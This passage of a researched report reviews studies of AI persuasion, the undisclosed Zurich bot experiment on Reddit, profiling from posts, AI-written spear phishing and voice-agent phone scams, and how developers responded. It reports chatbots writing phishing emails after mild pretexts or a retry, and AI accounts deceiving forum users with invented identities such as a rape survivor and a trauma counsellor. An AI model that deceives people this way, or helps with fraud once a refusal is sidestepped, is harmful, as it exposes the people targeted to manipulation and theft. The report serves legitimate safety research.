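The study also found that large changes in belief were more common after arguments against a conspiracy than after arguments for it, and that a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. Debunking conversations had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while misleading conversations had little effect. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This instruction would help on a hosted service, but not with an open-weight model.

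### Would it work outside an experiment?

All five studies used volunteers, many of them paid, who may behave differently from people who come across a chatbot in daily life. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to fit. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more cooperative or more suspicious. Nature Asia cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics.

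The conspiracy study provides some evidence that chatbots can persuade people other than careful, cooperative volunteers. Costello and colleagues repeated it with participants from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention, and belief still fell by 11 points. This was slightly less than in the main experiments, but the estimate was imprecise. Politeness is also a less likely explanation for the change because people in the study reported it again two months later.

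Another objection is that the experiments force people to pay attention. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average. But they had already opened a survey and started talking, which is the step a campaign would find hardest to get voters to take.

A method that persuades each person less can have a larger total effect if it reaches more people. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points, but only one voter in 100 will talk to it, so the average shift across all voters is 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves people by half a point and reaches half of all voters would produce an average shift of 0.25 points. Comparing effects per person therefore does not settle which method is the greater threat. Many people already use general-purpose chatbots, so the calculation would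 change if one of those started to favour a candidate. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid an artificial setting by testing AI-written arguments on Reddit users who did not know they were in an experiment.

How quickly the effects fade depends on the subject. A month after talking to GPT-4o about a political issue, people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change. Lin and colleagues report that roughly a third of the change in their election experiments remained after more than a month. In the conspiracy study, belief did not rise significantly over two months. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the reduction would have been 12.7 points.

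The difference may be due to what people hear afterwards. Voters keep hearing from both sides during a campaign, while someone who has learned that a favourite piece of evidence is false may never hear a good reply. None of the experiments tested this explanation. Even if the effect fades over a month, that would offer little protection against a campaign that held its conversations in the last week before a vote.

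The studies also mostly measured answers to survey questions. Lin and colleagues asked about candidate preference and also about voting intentions, which are closer to behaviour, but a person can report a weaker preference for a candidate and still vote for them. The studies give good evidence that chatbots can change the opinions people report, but much weaker evidence about how those people then act.

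### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of its most serious categories of risk. The beta version of its risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, listed four categories to track: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations. By then, Salvi and colleagues' first results had been public for a year and the conspiracy study for seven months, but the two largest studies had not yet appeared. OpenAI did not present the decision as a response to either of the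 earlier studies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) excludes persuasion because, according to OpenAI, it does not meet the policy's criteria. The revised policy covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that many of the problems persuasion poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and mentions its support for technical standards and state laws that would help people identify AI-generated content.

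This is consistent with OpenAI's definition. The experiments show that persuasion can be measured, but they don't point to thousands of deaths. The definition's weakness is that it leaves out damage to an election or to public trust unless someone can express it in casualties or dollars. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a policy covering every serious social harm would be worse at preventing catastrophes.

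In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected most strongly that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that need further study but do not yet meet its criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats into that category in the same revision. Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original policy, because other companies' policies lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, and suggested to Fortune that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory question.

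Under this policy, no level of persuasive ability now requires OpenAI to add safeguards before releasing a model. The company's rules for users still prohibit political manipulation, but they don't necessarily make a model refuse. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 argued for whatever political position the researchers assigned. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked it to promote conspiracy theories, while the other leading models they tested complied.

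## The undisclosed AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on the discussion website Reddit, from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. Unlike the participants in the earlier persuasion studies, the Reddit users had not agreed to take part. The team's members have stayed anonymous and never formally published their results. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft they circulated, claims that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

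The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply makes the user reconsider, they award it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change. This had long made the forum useful to researchers. *Winning Arguments* (2016), an earlier observational study of the forum, notes that the site shows people's reasoning, the full exchange and which arguments succeeded, all outside a laboratory.

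### How the accounts worked

The team used one AI model to leave out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to receive one of three kinds of reply:

- a generic reply, from a model that saw only the post
- a personalised reply, from a model that also had the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the user's last 100 posts and comments
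- a "community aligned" reply, from a version of GPT-4o with further training on comments that had earned deltas

The generic and personalised replies came from GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes later.

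Counts of the comments vary. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 in the archive that the forum's moderators later released. According to the draft, the team commented on 1,061 posts. The draft describes the experiment as still in progress, which may explain its lower figure.

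Many of the accounts used invented identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott quotes the team's instructions, which told the models not to lie about "facts and real events" but allowed them to "make up a persona". Trott considers this a plain contradiction, since a made-up past is a lie about real events. The instructions for guessing users' traits also falsely stated that the users had consented.

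Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the archived comments claimed an invented personal, professional or demographic identity in the first person. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, and 75 per cent cited outside sources such as laws or research. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked samples of its labels and found them reliable. They also report that human commenters on the forum rely much less on such claims to authority, but this comparison is weaker because the human figures come from earlier studies of other discussions.

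### What the deltas show

The draft reports how often each kind of comment earned a delta.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

It also ranks the personalised replies in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters for persuasiveness, which it describes as approaching a level experts associate with existential risks from AI.

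Random assignment makes the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply fairly trustworthy. Personal information had no clear benefit, since the results with and without it, 18.0 and 16.8 per cent, are well within each other's intervals. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that such information adds very little. Profiling users without their permission, one of the most criticised parts of the experiment, therefore seems to have made the replies hardly more persuasive.

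The comparison with people is much less reliable because the team did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. Its human rate is the average for everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote one sentence. The AI replies had a median length of 226 words, and each had been chosen over 15 alternatives. The political scientist Kevin Munger objected that the draft does not control for effort or truth (Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*). A person who wrote at length and invented a suitable life story for every discussion might also do far better than average. In a fair test, motivated people would have answered a random selection of the same posts, at the same length and speed. The draft says that its results hold after accounting for how quickly the AI replied, but it gives no figures.

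Munger considered the missing data an even worse problem. The team dropped every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. People who found the replies unconvincing or annoying may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the AI's success rate. Munger thought this bias could explain the whole effect.

Judging by the draft's numbers, excluding deleted posts could explain most of the gap between the AI and human rates, but probably not all of it. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. Even if they earned none on the deleted posts, the rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, which is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments give a similar rate, 7.7 per cent. Neither figure is a proper estimate, but both are less than half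 of the headline rates.

A delta is also a rough measure of persuasion. The forum exists for people willing to reconsider, and a user can award a delta for a good point without changing their mind for long. Nobody followed up with the users. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that some of those users may have been bots themselves.

The draft also claims that users never suspected the accounts of posting AI-generated comments, and suggests that networks of AI accounts could therefore blend into online communities. But the team told users that Reddit's systems had hidden the posts of 21 of its initial 34 accounts within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The team had also planned to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated, which would have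 removed the most obvious clues.

The draft has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot redo its analysis because the public archive does not show which model or method produced each comment. It is reasonable evidence that AI comments can be persuasive on a real forum, but it provides little evidence of how much more persuasive they are than comments by people trying equally hard.

### From disclosure to withdrawal

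The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university says such advice is not binding. The draft nevertheless states that the committee approved the study. The moderators also complained that the team later added personalisation without asking for another review.

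The team contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had finished posting, and asked to tell members what it had done. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and one of them said the researchers refused, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). The researchers did apologise, in their statement to the forum, for breaking its rule against AI comments. The moderators then complained to the university, which replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

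On Saturday 26 April, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. They published the account names and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. On Monday, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team, but he did not specify the demands.

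The university changed its position within days. It announced an investigation and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments began. It also said the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. By then the researchers were facing a legal threat and, according to a message one of them sent to a colleague, dozens of death threats.

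The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so nobody then employed or enrolled there was working on it. This is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator, unless that was someone other than the lead researcher.

### Was the deception justified?

The researchers argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that they could not study it properly if users knew about the experiment. Real propagandists do not identify themselves, and paid volunteers who know that someone will try to persuade them may react differently. The researchers also said that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000.

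The manual check was a limited safeguard. The team's registered plan allowed it to happen "before or shortly after" a comment appeared, so users could have read a harmful comment before it was checked. The reviewers also evidently let a bot pose as a rape survivor. The small number of comments is a better argument that the harm to any one reader was limited, but it does not address the damage to trust. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still believe that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)).

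Other specialists in online research were harsher. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology told The Atlantic that the experiment was the worst ethics violation in internet research she had seen. Several considered it worse than a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered what users saw to test the effect on their moods. Trott questioned the defence, noting that if secret persuasion by AI is dangerous enough to justify the experiment, it is odd to assume that the experiment itself did little harm.

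The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said a committee might let researchers proceed without consent if the risks were no greater than those of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge was valuable enough to justify it. The researchers should also tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, much as researchers in a school need the school's permission.

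The experiment does badly by these standards. Hurst thought it probably couldn't be called low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist, though she admitted she might not have predicted this in advance. The comparison with humans was also weak, so the experiment produced less knowledge that could justify the deception.

The researchers' best argument, that no other method would do, is only partly right. Consent does not require telling participants everything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of randomised experiments, everyone agreed to take part without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. That design can test whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people, and it has the control group that the Reddit experiment lacked. But it cannot show how people behave when they don't know they are in a study, which was the Zurich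 design's one real advantage.

### Who received the blame

Reddit threatened the university and the researchers, the moderators complained to the university, and the university promised to change how it reviews research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not seem to have commented publicly, and none of the main complainants asked them to change their models. The moderators cited OpenAI as a good example because it had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unwitting users.

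There was reason to question the developers. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policy restricted false online engagement and required users to tell people when they were dealing with an automated system. The experiment appears to have broken both rules for months without OpenAI stopping it. OpenAI and Anthropic could have suspended the team's access to their hosted models, but Meta could not have cut off access to downloaded copies of Llama.

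Under the OECD's definitions, the secret posting could be an incident if it violated people's rights, but the models' ability to earn deltas would be a hazard at most. The public reaction also focused more on the secret posting than on the models' persuasive ability, as did the AI Incident Database, whose entry describes an unauthorised study and fabricated identities. This emphasis is understandable, because identifiable accounts had deceived people in a place they trusted, while the persuasive ability was not very surprising. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding fitted what laboratory experiments had already shown.

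Some people also considered the risk of others using AI in this way. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that he felt violated but that the team was right about the challenges AI poses. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research wanted people to know when they had been systematically influenced, whether by a scientist, a company or anyone else with a language model. Reddit promised to get better at detecting fake accounts, which, unlike stricter university ethics reviews, would also make things harder for a real propagandist.

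## Inferring personal details, phishing and phone scams

The University of Zurich team had a model guess personal details about some of the Reddit users it later tried to persuade. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a different university, had already measured how accurate such guesses could be. Later studies tested whether models could use personal information in phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away private information) or obtain passwords over the phone.

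### Personal details from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer each person's sex, age, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5 per cent of the time and a correct answer among its first three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 per cent) and least accurate on income (62.5 per cent), and it scored 86.2 per cent on location.

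The researchers did not know the true answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with two members of the team, who read the comments carefully and recorded what they could work out. They had help from search engines and the names of the forums, which the models did not see. The two readers were reasonably sure of 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of 520 people), even though the researchers had picked forums likely to contain personal details. GPT-4's 85.5 per cent applies only to those answers, about a quarter of the total, so it does not mean that a model can work out most facts about most people.

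The cost comparison is more worrying. The two readers needed 112 hours, worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Staab and colleagues describe GPT-4 as 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares the readers' combined working time with the elapsed time of eight GPT-4 processes running at once, and adding up the time of all eight reduces it to about 30 times faster. The cost per person profiled still fell from over $4 to about 4 cents, which makes it affordable to profile people in bulk.

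Even after a commercial tool deleted every place name it recognised from the text, GPT-4 still identified about 55 per cent of locations correctly, often from local slang or context.

Before publishing, Staab and colleagues shared their data with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and they report an active discussion with the companies. At the time, the models rarely refused. Meta's Llama 2 models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's models refused 2.8 per cent and Google's refused 10.7 per cent. Many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to other sensitive content, such as domestic violence.

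More recent chatbots refuse some direct requests for private information. EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* reports that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI at first refused to give someone's home address, though xAI's Grok appears to have given out addresses in an earlier case. These refusals do not show that developers have fixed the problem Staab and colleagues found, because looking up an address is a different task from inferring where someone lives from their writing.

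### Locating photographs with o3

In April 2025, ordinary users noticed that OpenAI's new o3 model could often tell where a photograph had been taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison described testing it on his own photo. He first had to turn off ChatGPT's memory features, because the model otherwise drew on his earlier conversations. Anyone who repeats the test with memory on could easily overestimate what o3 can infer from a picture alone.

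Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, ran a more careful test. In GeoGuessr, people guess locations from street-level images. According to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025), o3 guessed better than Patterson in only two of five rounds but narrowly won on total score because its best guesses were very close to the true locations. Patterson also attached false location data to some images, and o3 detected that the coordinates did not match the scenery.

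Five rounds are too few to rank o3 against human experts, and game images differ from the holiday or home photos a stalker might use. Still, the match makes it hard to attribute o3's successes to hidden location data. Both men were using a feature that any subscriber could get for $20 a month, not reporting a fault for OpenAI to fix.

### Phishing emails to university volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether personal information makes phishing work. The researchers built a tool that used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each target and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email using what it found. The search found accurate and useful information for 88 per cent of targets and the wrong person for 4 per cent. The models never refused to do this research, a year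 after Staab and colleagues had warned OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of profiling.

The team recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and randomly assigned each to receive one of four kinds of email. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column gives 95 per cent intervals based on those counts.

| Email | Clicked the link | Share | Plausible range |
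|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Written by AI, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The AI emails clearly outperformed the generic one. It is much less certain that they matched the human experts' emails, because with groups this small, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The AI also wrote a different message for each person, while the experts wrote a single one meant to suit a whole group of students and researchers, so the comparison didn't isolate writing skill. Experts who had researched each target might have done better.

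Heiding and colleagues also did the same work by hand for four targets. It took about 34 minutes per target, far slower than the automated version, which cost about 4 cents per target in computing fees. They estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. However, they measured only clicks, and took the share of clicks that lead to payment from ordinary online marketing, where it ranges from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent. At the low end, even the fully automated method would pay less than an average American job. They estimate that a scammer in a low-wage country would need to target about 2,900 to 54,000 people to recover the cost of building the tool.

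The same models could help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is a very small sample for a filter that would have to handle millions of legitimate messages, and the true false alarm rate could still be above 10 per cent.

The paper's main text does not mention telling the developers beforehand. Most models declined openly malicious requests, but the researchers easily got around these refusals. They point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also block honest users. This makes phishing harder to prevent through refusals than, for example, help with weapons.

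### The Reuters test on older people

In *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), Reuters reporters working with Heiding asked six chatbots for emails designed to deceive older Americans. The chatbots mostly refused when the request was plainly fraudulent, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. They were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request and then fulfilled it a few minutes later in a new conversation, so a scammer might only need to try again.

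The reporters chose the nine most convincing emails from dozens, and Heiding sent several to each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. About 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked on a link. They clicked on links in emails written by Meta AI, Grok and Claude, but not in those by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Reuters warns that the test was not designed to compare chatbots.

Reuters compares the 11 per cent of volunteers who clicked with a figure from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients fooled employees with 5.8 per cent of their test emails. The rates are not directly comparable because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of emails. If each volunteer received three emails and the dozen or so who clicked did so once, the rate per email would be about 4 per cent, below Proofpoint's. The test is good evidence that chatbots will write phishing emails that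 deceive some older people. It included no emails written by people, so it cannot show that the chatbots' emails work better than a scammer's own.

The companies' answers varied:

- Google said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards after Reuters told it about the results, but would not give details.
- Anthropic said that phishing breaks its rules and that it may suspend users who attempt it.
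- Meta called misuse an industry-wide challenge and said it invests in safeguards.
- OpenAI declined to comment on the results, though it said that it looks for scammers and cuts them off.
- xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

Google was the only one of the companies to announce a change, and its chatbot, Gemini, was the only one whose emails Heiding had not sent to volunteers. OpenAI had already written in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails and that it had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Two and a half years later, Reuters had little trouble getting such emails from GPT-5. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suggested a commercial reason for weak refusals, since the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

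### Phone scams by voice agents

The Illinois group behind the 2024 hacking papers tested a later stage of fraud, in which the scammer already has the victim on the phone. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected the voice version of GPT-4o to a web browser and had it attempt five common scams, five times each. One of the researchers played a victim who believed the caller. The websites were real, and the team checked by hand whether each scam had worked, for example whether money had left the bank account.

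| Scam | Successes in five calls | Length of successful calls | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank | 1 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Posing as the tax authority to get a gift card | 1 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

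The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 calls, or 36 per cent, with a plausible range of about 20 to 55 per cent. The cost figures leave out failed calls. If those cost as much as the successful ones, a completed bank transfer would cost about $12.50, still far less than a thief might take. Many calls failed because the agent misheard a username or password, which better speech recognition would make less common. When bank transfers failed, it was because the agent made mistakes on a complicated website.

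The 36 per cent is the agent's success rate with a "victim" who always cooperated eventually, so it does not measure the chance of defrauding someone who answers the phone. If only one person in 100 believed the caller, the agent would succeed in about one call in 280. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test persuasion, and cite Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment as evidence that models can be convincing. That experiment tested whether models could change people's views on topics such as school uniforms, which is quite different from getting someone to read out a password.

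The paper does not say whether the researchers told OpenAI before publishing, though they kept their code private partly to give developers time to build defences. Tech Monitor reports that OpenAI responded by welcoming such research as a way to make ChatGPT safer, and by pointing to its limits on GPT-4o's voices and to improvements in newer models such as o1-preview. Restricting voices makes it harder to imitate a particular person, but a caller who claims to work for a bank does not need a familiar voice. PaymentsJournal's *New ChatGPT Model Can Be Exploited for Voice Scams* adds that OpenAI promised its next version would be its safest yet. Neither article describes a specific change OpenAI made because of the study.

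### Why volunteers differ from victims

All the phishing volunteers had agreed to receive emails. Heiding and colleagues told theirs to expect targeted marketing and revealed the real purpose only afterwards. The Zurich team could have sought this kind of partial consent on Reddit. But it may have raised the click rate, because people who have signed up for a university study may trust a message about research more than they otherwise would. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email. The sign-up form had also asked for each person's affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right individual.

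Researchers also can't ethically follow a scam to its end. Clicking a link in Heiding's tests led to a survey or an explanation, so nobody knows how many people would have entered their bank details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a later study of emails based on people's social media posts, had volunteers rate how suspicious the emails seemed instead of measuring clicks, because sending the emails to their targets raised "substantial ethical concerns". Volunteers asked to judge an email are probably more alert than people hurrying through an inbox.

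Staged phone calls may also understate the obstacles a scammer's agent would face. Banks often check whether they recognise the device used for a login or transfer, and Fang and colleagues do not say whether the bank in their test did.

### Scammers who use chatbots

Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. OpenAI reports in *Scam operations* (2025) that it banned networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and that they mostly used its models to do familiar work faster, especially translating and writing messages. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. But OpenAI can count only the scammers it detects, and one scammer's conversation may produce messages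 for many victims.

By 2026, some operations had automated more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young Indonesian men using both ordinary ChatGPT use and an automated chatbot. According to *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), OpenAI thought the scam likely defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI also banned another Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. That network may have contacted hundreds of people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and its users mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

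The largest figures come from an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline. AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports that specialised software for scam centres ran on American models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini. One worker, who was trafficked to Myanmar, said he used it to chat with more than 100 people at a time. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. Scammers who bought such software took in tens of millions of dollars, though the payment records cannot show how much they would have stolen without it.

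These cases involve real losses, which the experiments could not measure. They suggest that low cost and translation matter more to scammers than unusually persuasive writing. They provide less evidence of the fully automated phone scams that Fang and colleagues tested. Help Net Security's *ScamAgent shows how AI could power the next wave of scam calls* notes that people still make most scam calls, although the tools to automate them already exist.

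## How developers received and answered the findings

Google retrained Gemini after the Reuters phishing test, but in most other cases no developer is known to have changed anything and credited the outside finding. In the table below, a dash means that published accounts don't mention such a step, though the company may have taken it privately. "No public record found" means that the developer does not appear to have replied in public at all. The table omits RAND's 2024 exercise because RAND did not name the two models it used.

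| Finding | Told before publication? | Public answer? | Model or safeguards changed? | Policy changed? | Called an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chemistry agent, April 2023 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MIT classroom exercise, June 2023 | – | OpenAI cited it in its own trial | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 without safeguards, October 2023 | – | No public record found from Meta | Meta could not recall downloaded copies | – | No public record found |
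| Inferring personal details, October 2023 | Yes, four companies | Private discussion only | Chatbots later refused some requests for addresses; no known link | – | – |
| GPT-4 hacking agents, February–April 2024 | Yes | – | OpenAI's filters blocked exploit attempts by 2026; no known link | – | – |
| GPT-4 debates, March 2024 | – | – | – | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, for other stated reasons | – |
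| Phone scams, October 2024 | – | Yes | No specific change announced | – | – |
| Tests of DeepSeek-R1, early 2025 | – | Safety report in September 2025 | Filter on DeepSeek's own service; no known link | – | – |
| Virology test, April 2025 | Yes, months earlier | OpenAI answered; Google declined to comment | OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards without crediting the test | xAI's risk framework acknowledged the research | – |
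| AI comments on Reddit, April 2025 | – | No public record found | – | – | No public record found |
| UK persuasion study, July 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reuters phishing test, September 2025 | Yes, at least Google | Most companies | Google retrained Gemini | – | – |
| US government tests of DeepSeek, September 2025 | – | No public record found | – | – | No public record found |

The last column contains no "yes", which means that no developer is known to have started any internal incident process because of an outsider's test. This is expected under the OECD's definitions, since most of these tests harmed nobody.

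### Secrecy, in-house studies and silence

OpenAI asked the Illinois group to withhold its prompts, the only such request in these cases. A request like this can be sensible and also serve the company's interests.

OpenAI also ran its own study, the January 2024 trial with 100 people. Developers can run such studies better than outsiders in one respect, because they can give volunteers a version of the model that does not refuse requests. But the developer also chooses what to measure, where to set the threshold for concern and whether to publish. OpenAI published its results in enough detail for readers to question its statistics.

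Developers most often responded publicly by describing safeguards that they already had or had just introduced. OpenAI did this for findings about phone scams and virology, and Anthropic and Meta did it for findings about phishing. Such a response is relevant to a finding that a model refuses too little, but it doesn't address a finding that a model knows more than most specialists. Safeguards may still matter more for public safety than how much the model knows.

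The companies faced few consequences for not replying, since none of the researchers could compel them to. Their silence was also sometimes reasonable. The MIT class, for example, kept no detailed records, so a developer that wanted to investigate would have had little to work with.

### Did any finding cause a change?

Developers release new models every few months and usually revise their safeguards each time, so some improvement will follow almost any finding. Showing convincingly that the finding caused the improvement requires more evidence, such as a statement from the developer or a change too specific to have another explanation.

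Google's retraining of Gemini comes closest, because Google itself said it acted after hearing from Reuters. It gave no details that would let anyone check how much difference the retraining made.

OpenAI cited the 2023 biology studies when it reported its own trial. The studies came early enough to have prompted the trial, but OpenAI did not present it as a reply to any of them. RAND's full results came out only days before OpenAI's, too late to have prompted a trial of that size.

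The virology test's influence on safeguards is harder to judge. OpenAI had already released o3 with new safeguards when it responded to the published results, so publication cannot have caused them. But the researchers had sent the companies their results months before, and this could have prompted the safeguards. The results are less likely to have influenced Anthropic, which had released an earlier model without the stricter protections even though it scored above experts. Only xAI named the research in a policy document.

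The filters that blocked exploit attempts in 2026 came two years after the Illinois papers. By then the models had become far better at hacking, which would have given OpenAI a strong reason to add filters even without those papers. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category after the first studies had found an effect, the opposite of what one would expect if the findings had led to more safeguards.

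The cause of DeepSeek's safety report is better documented. DeepSeek produced it because *Nature*'s reviewers asked for more about safety, not because of any of the outside tests. The company wanted the journal to publish its paper, which gave the reviewers leverage that Cisco and Anthropic lacked.

### Where a finder could take a result

A researcher who found something worrying in a released model between 2023 and 2025 could report it through a personal contact at the company, a general support address or a bug bounty programme, or could publish it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) said that personal contacts often mattered. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to the company's programmes, while people without connections might never hear back. There was no shared understanding of whether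 to notify a company before publishing, or of how much to publish. Co-author Daniel Kang's Illinois group had by then published the first of its hacking papers but not the second.

Companies also invited outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it reported working on o3 with the US and UK government institutes and with the testing groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. This helped the invited organisations but not a virologist or security researcher who noticed something after the launch.

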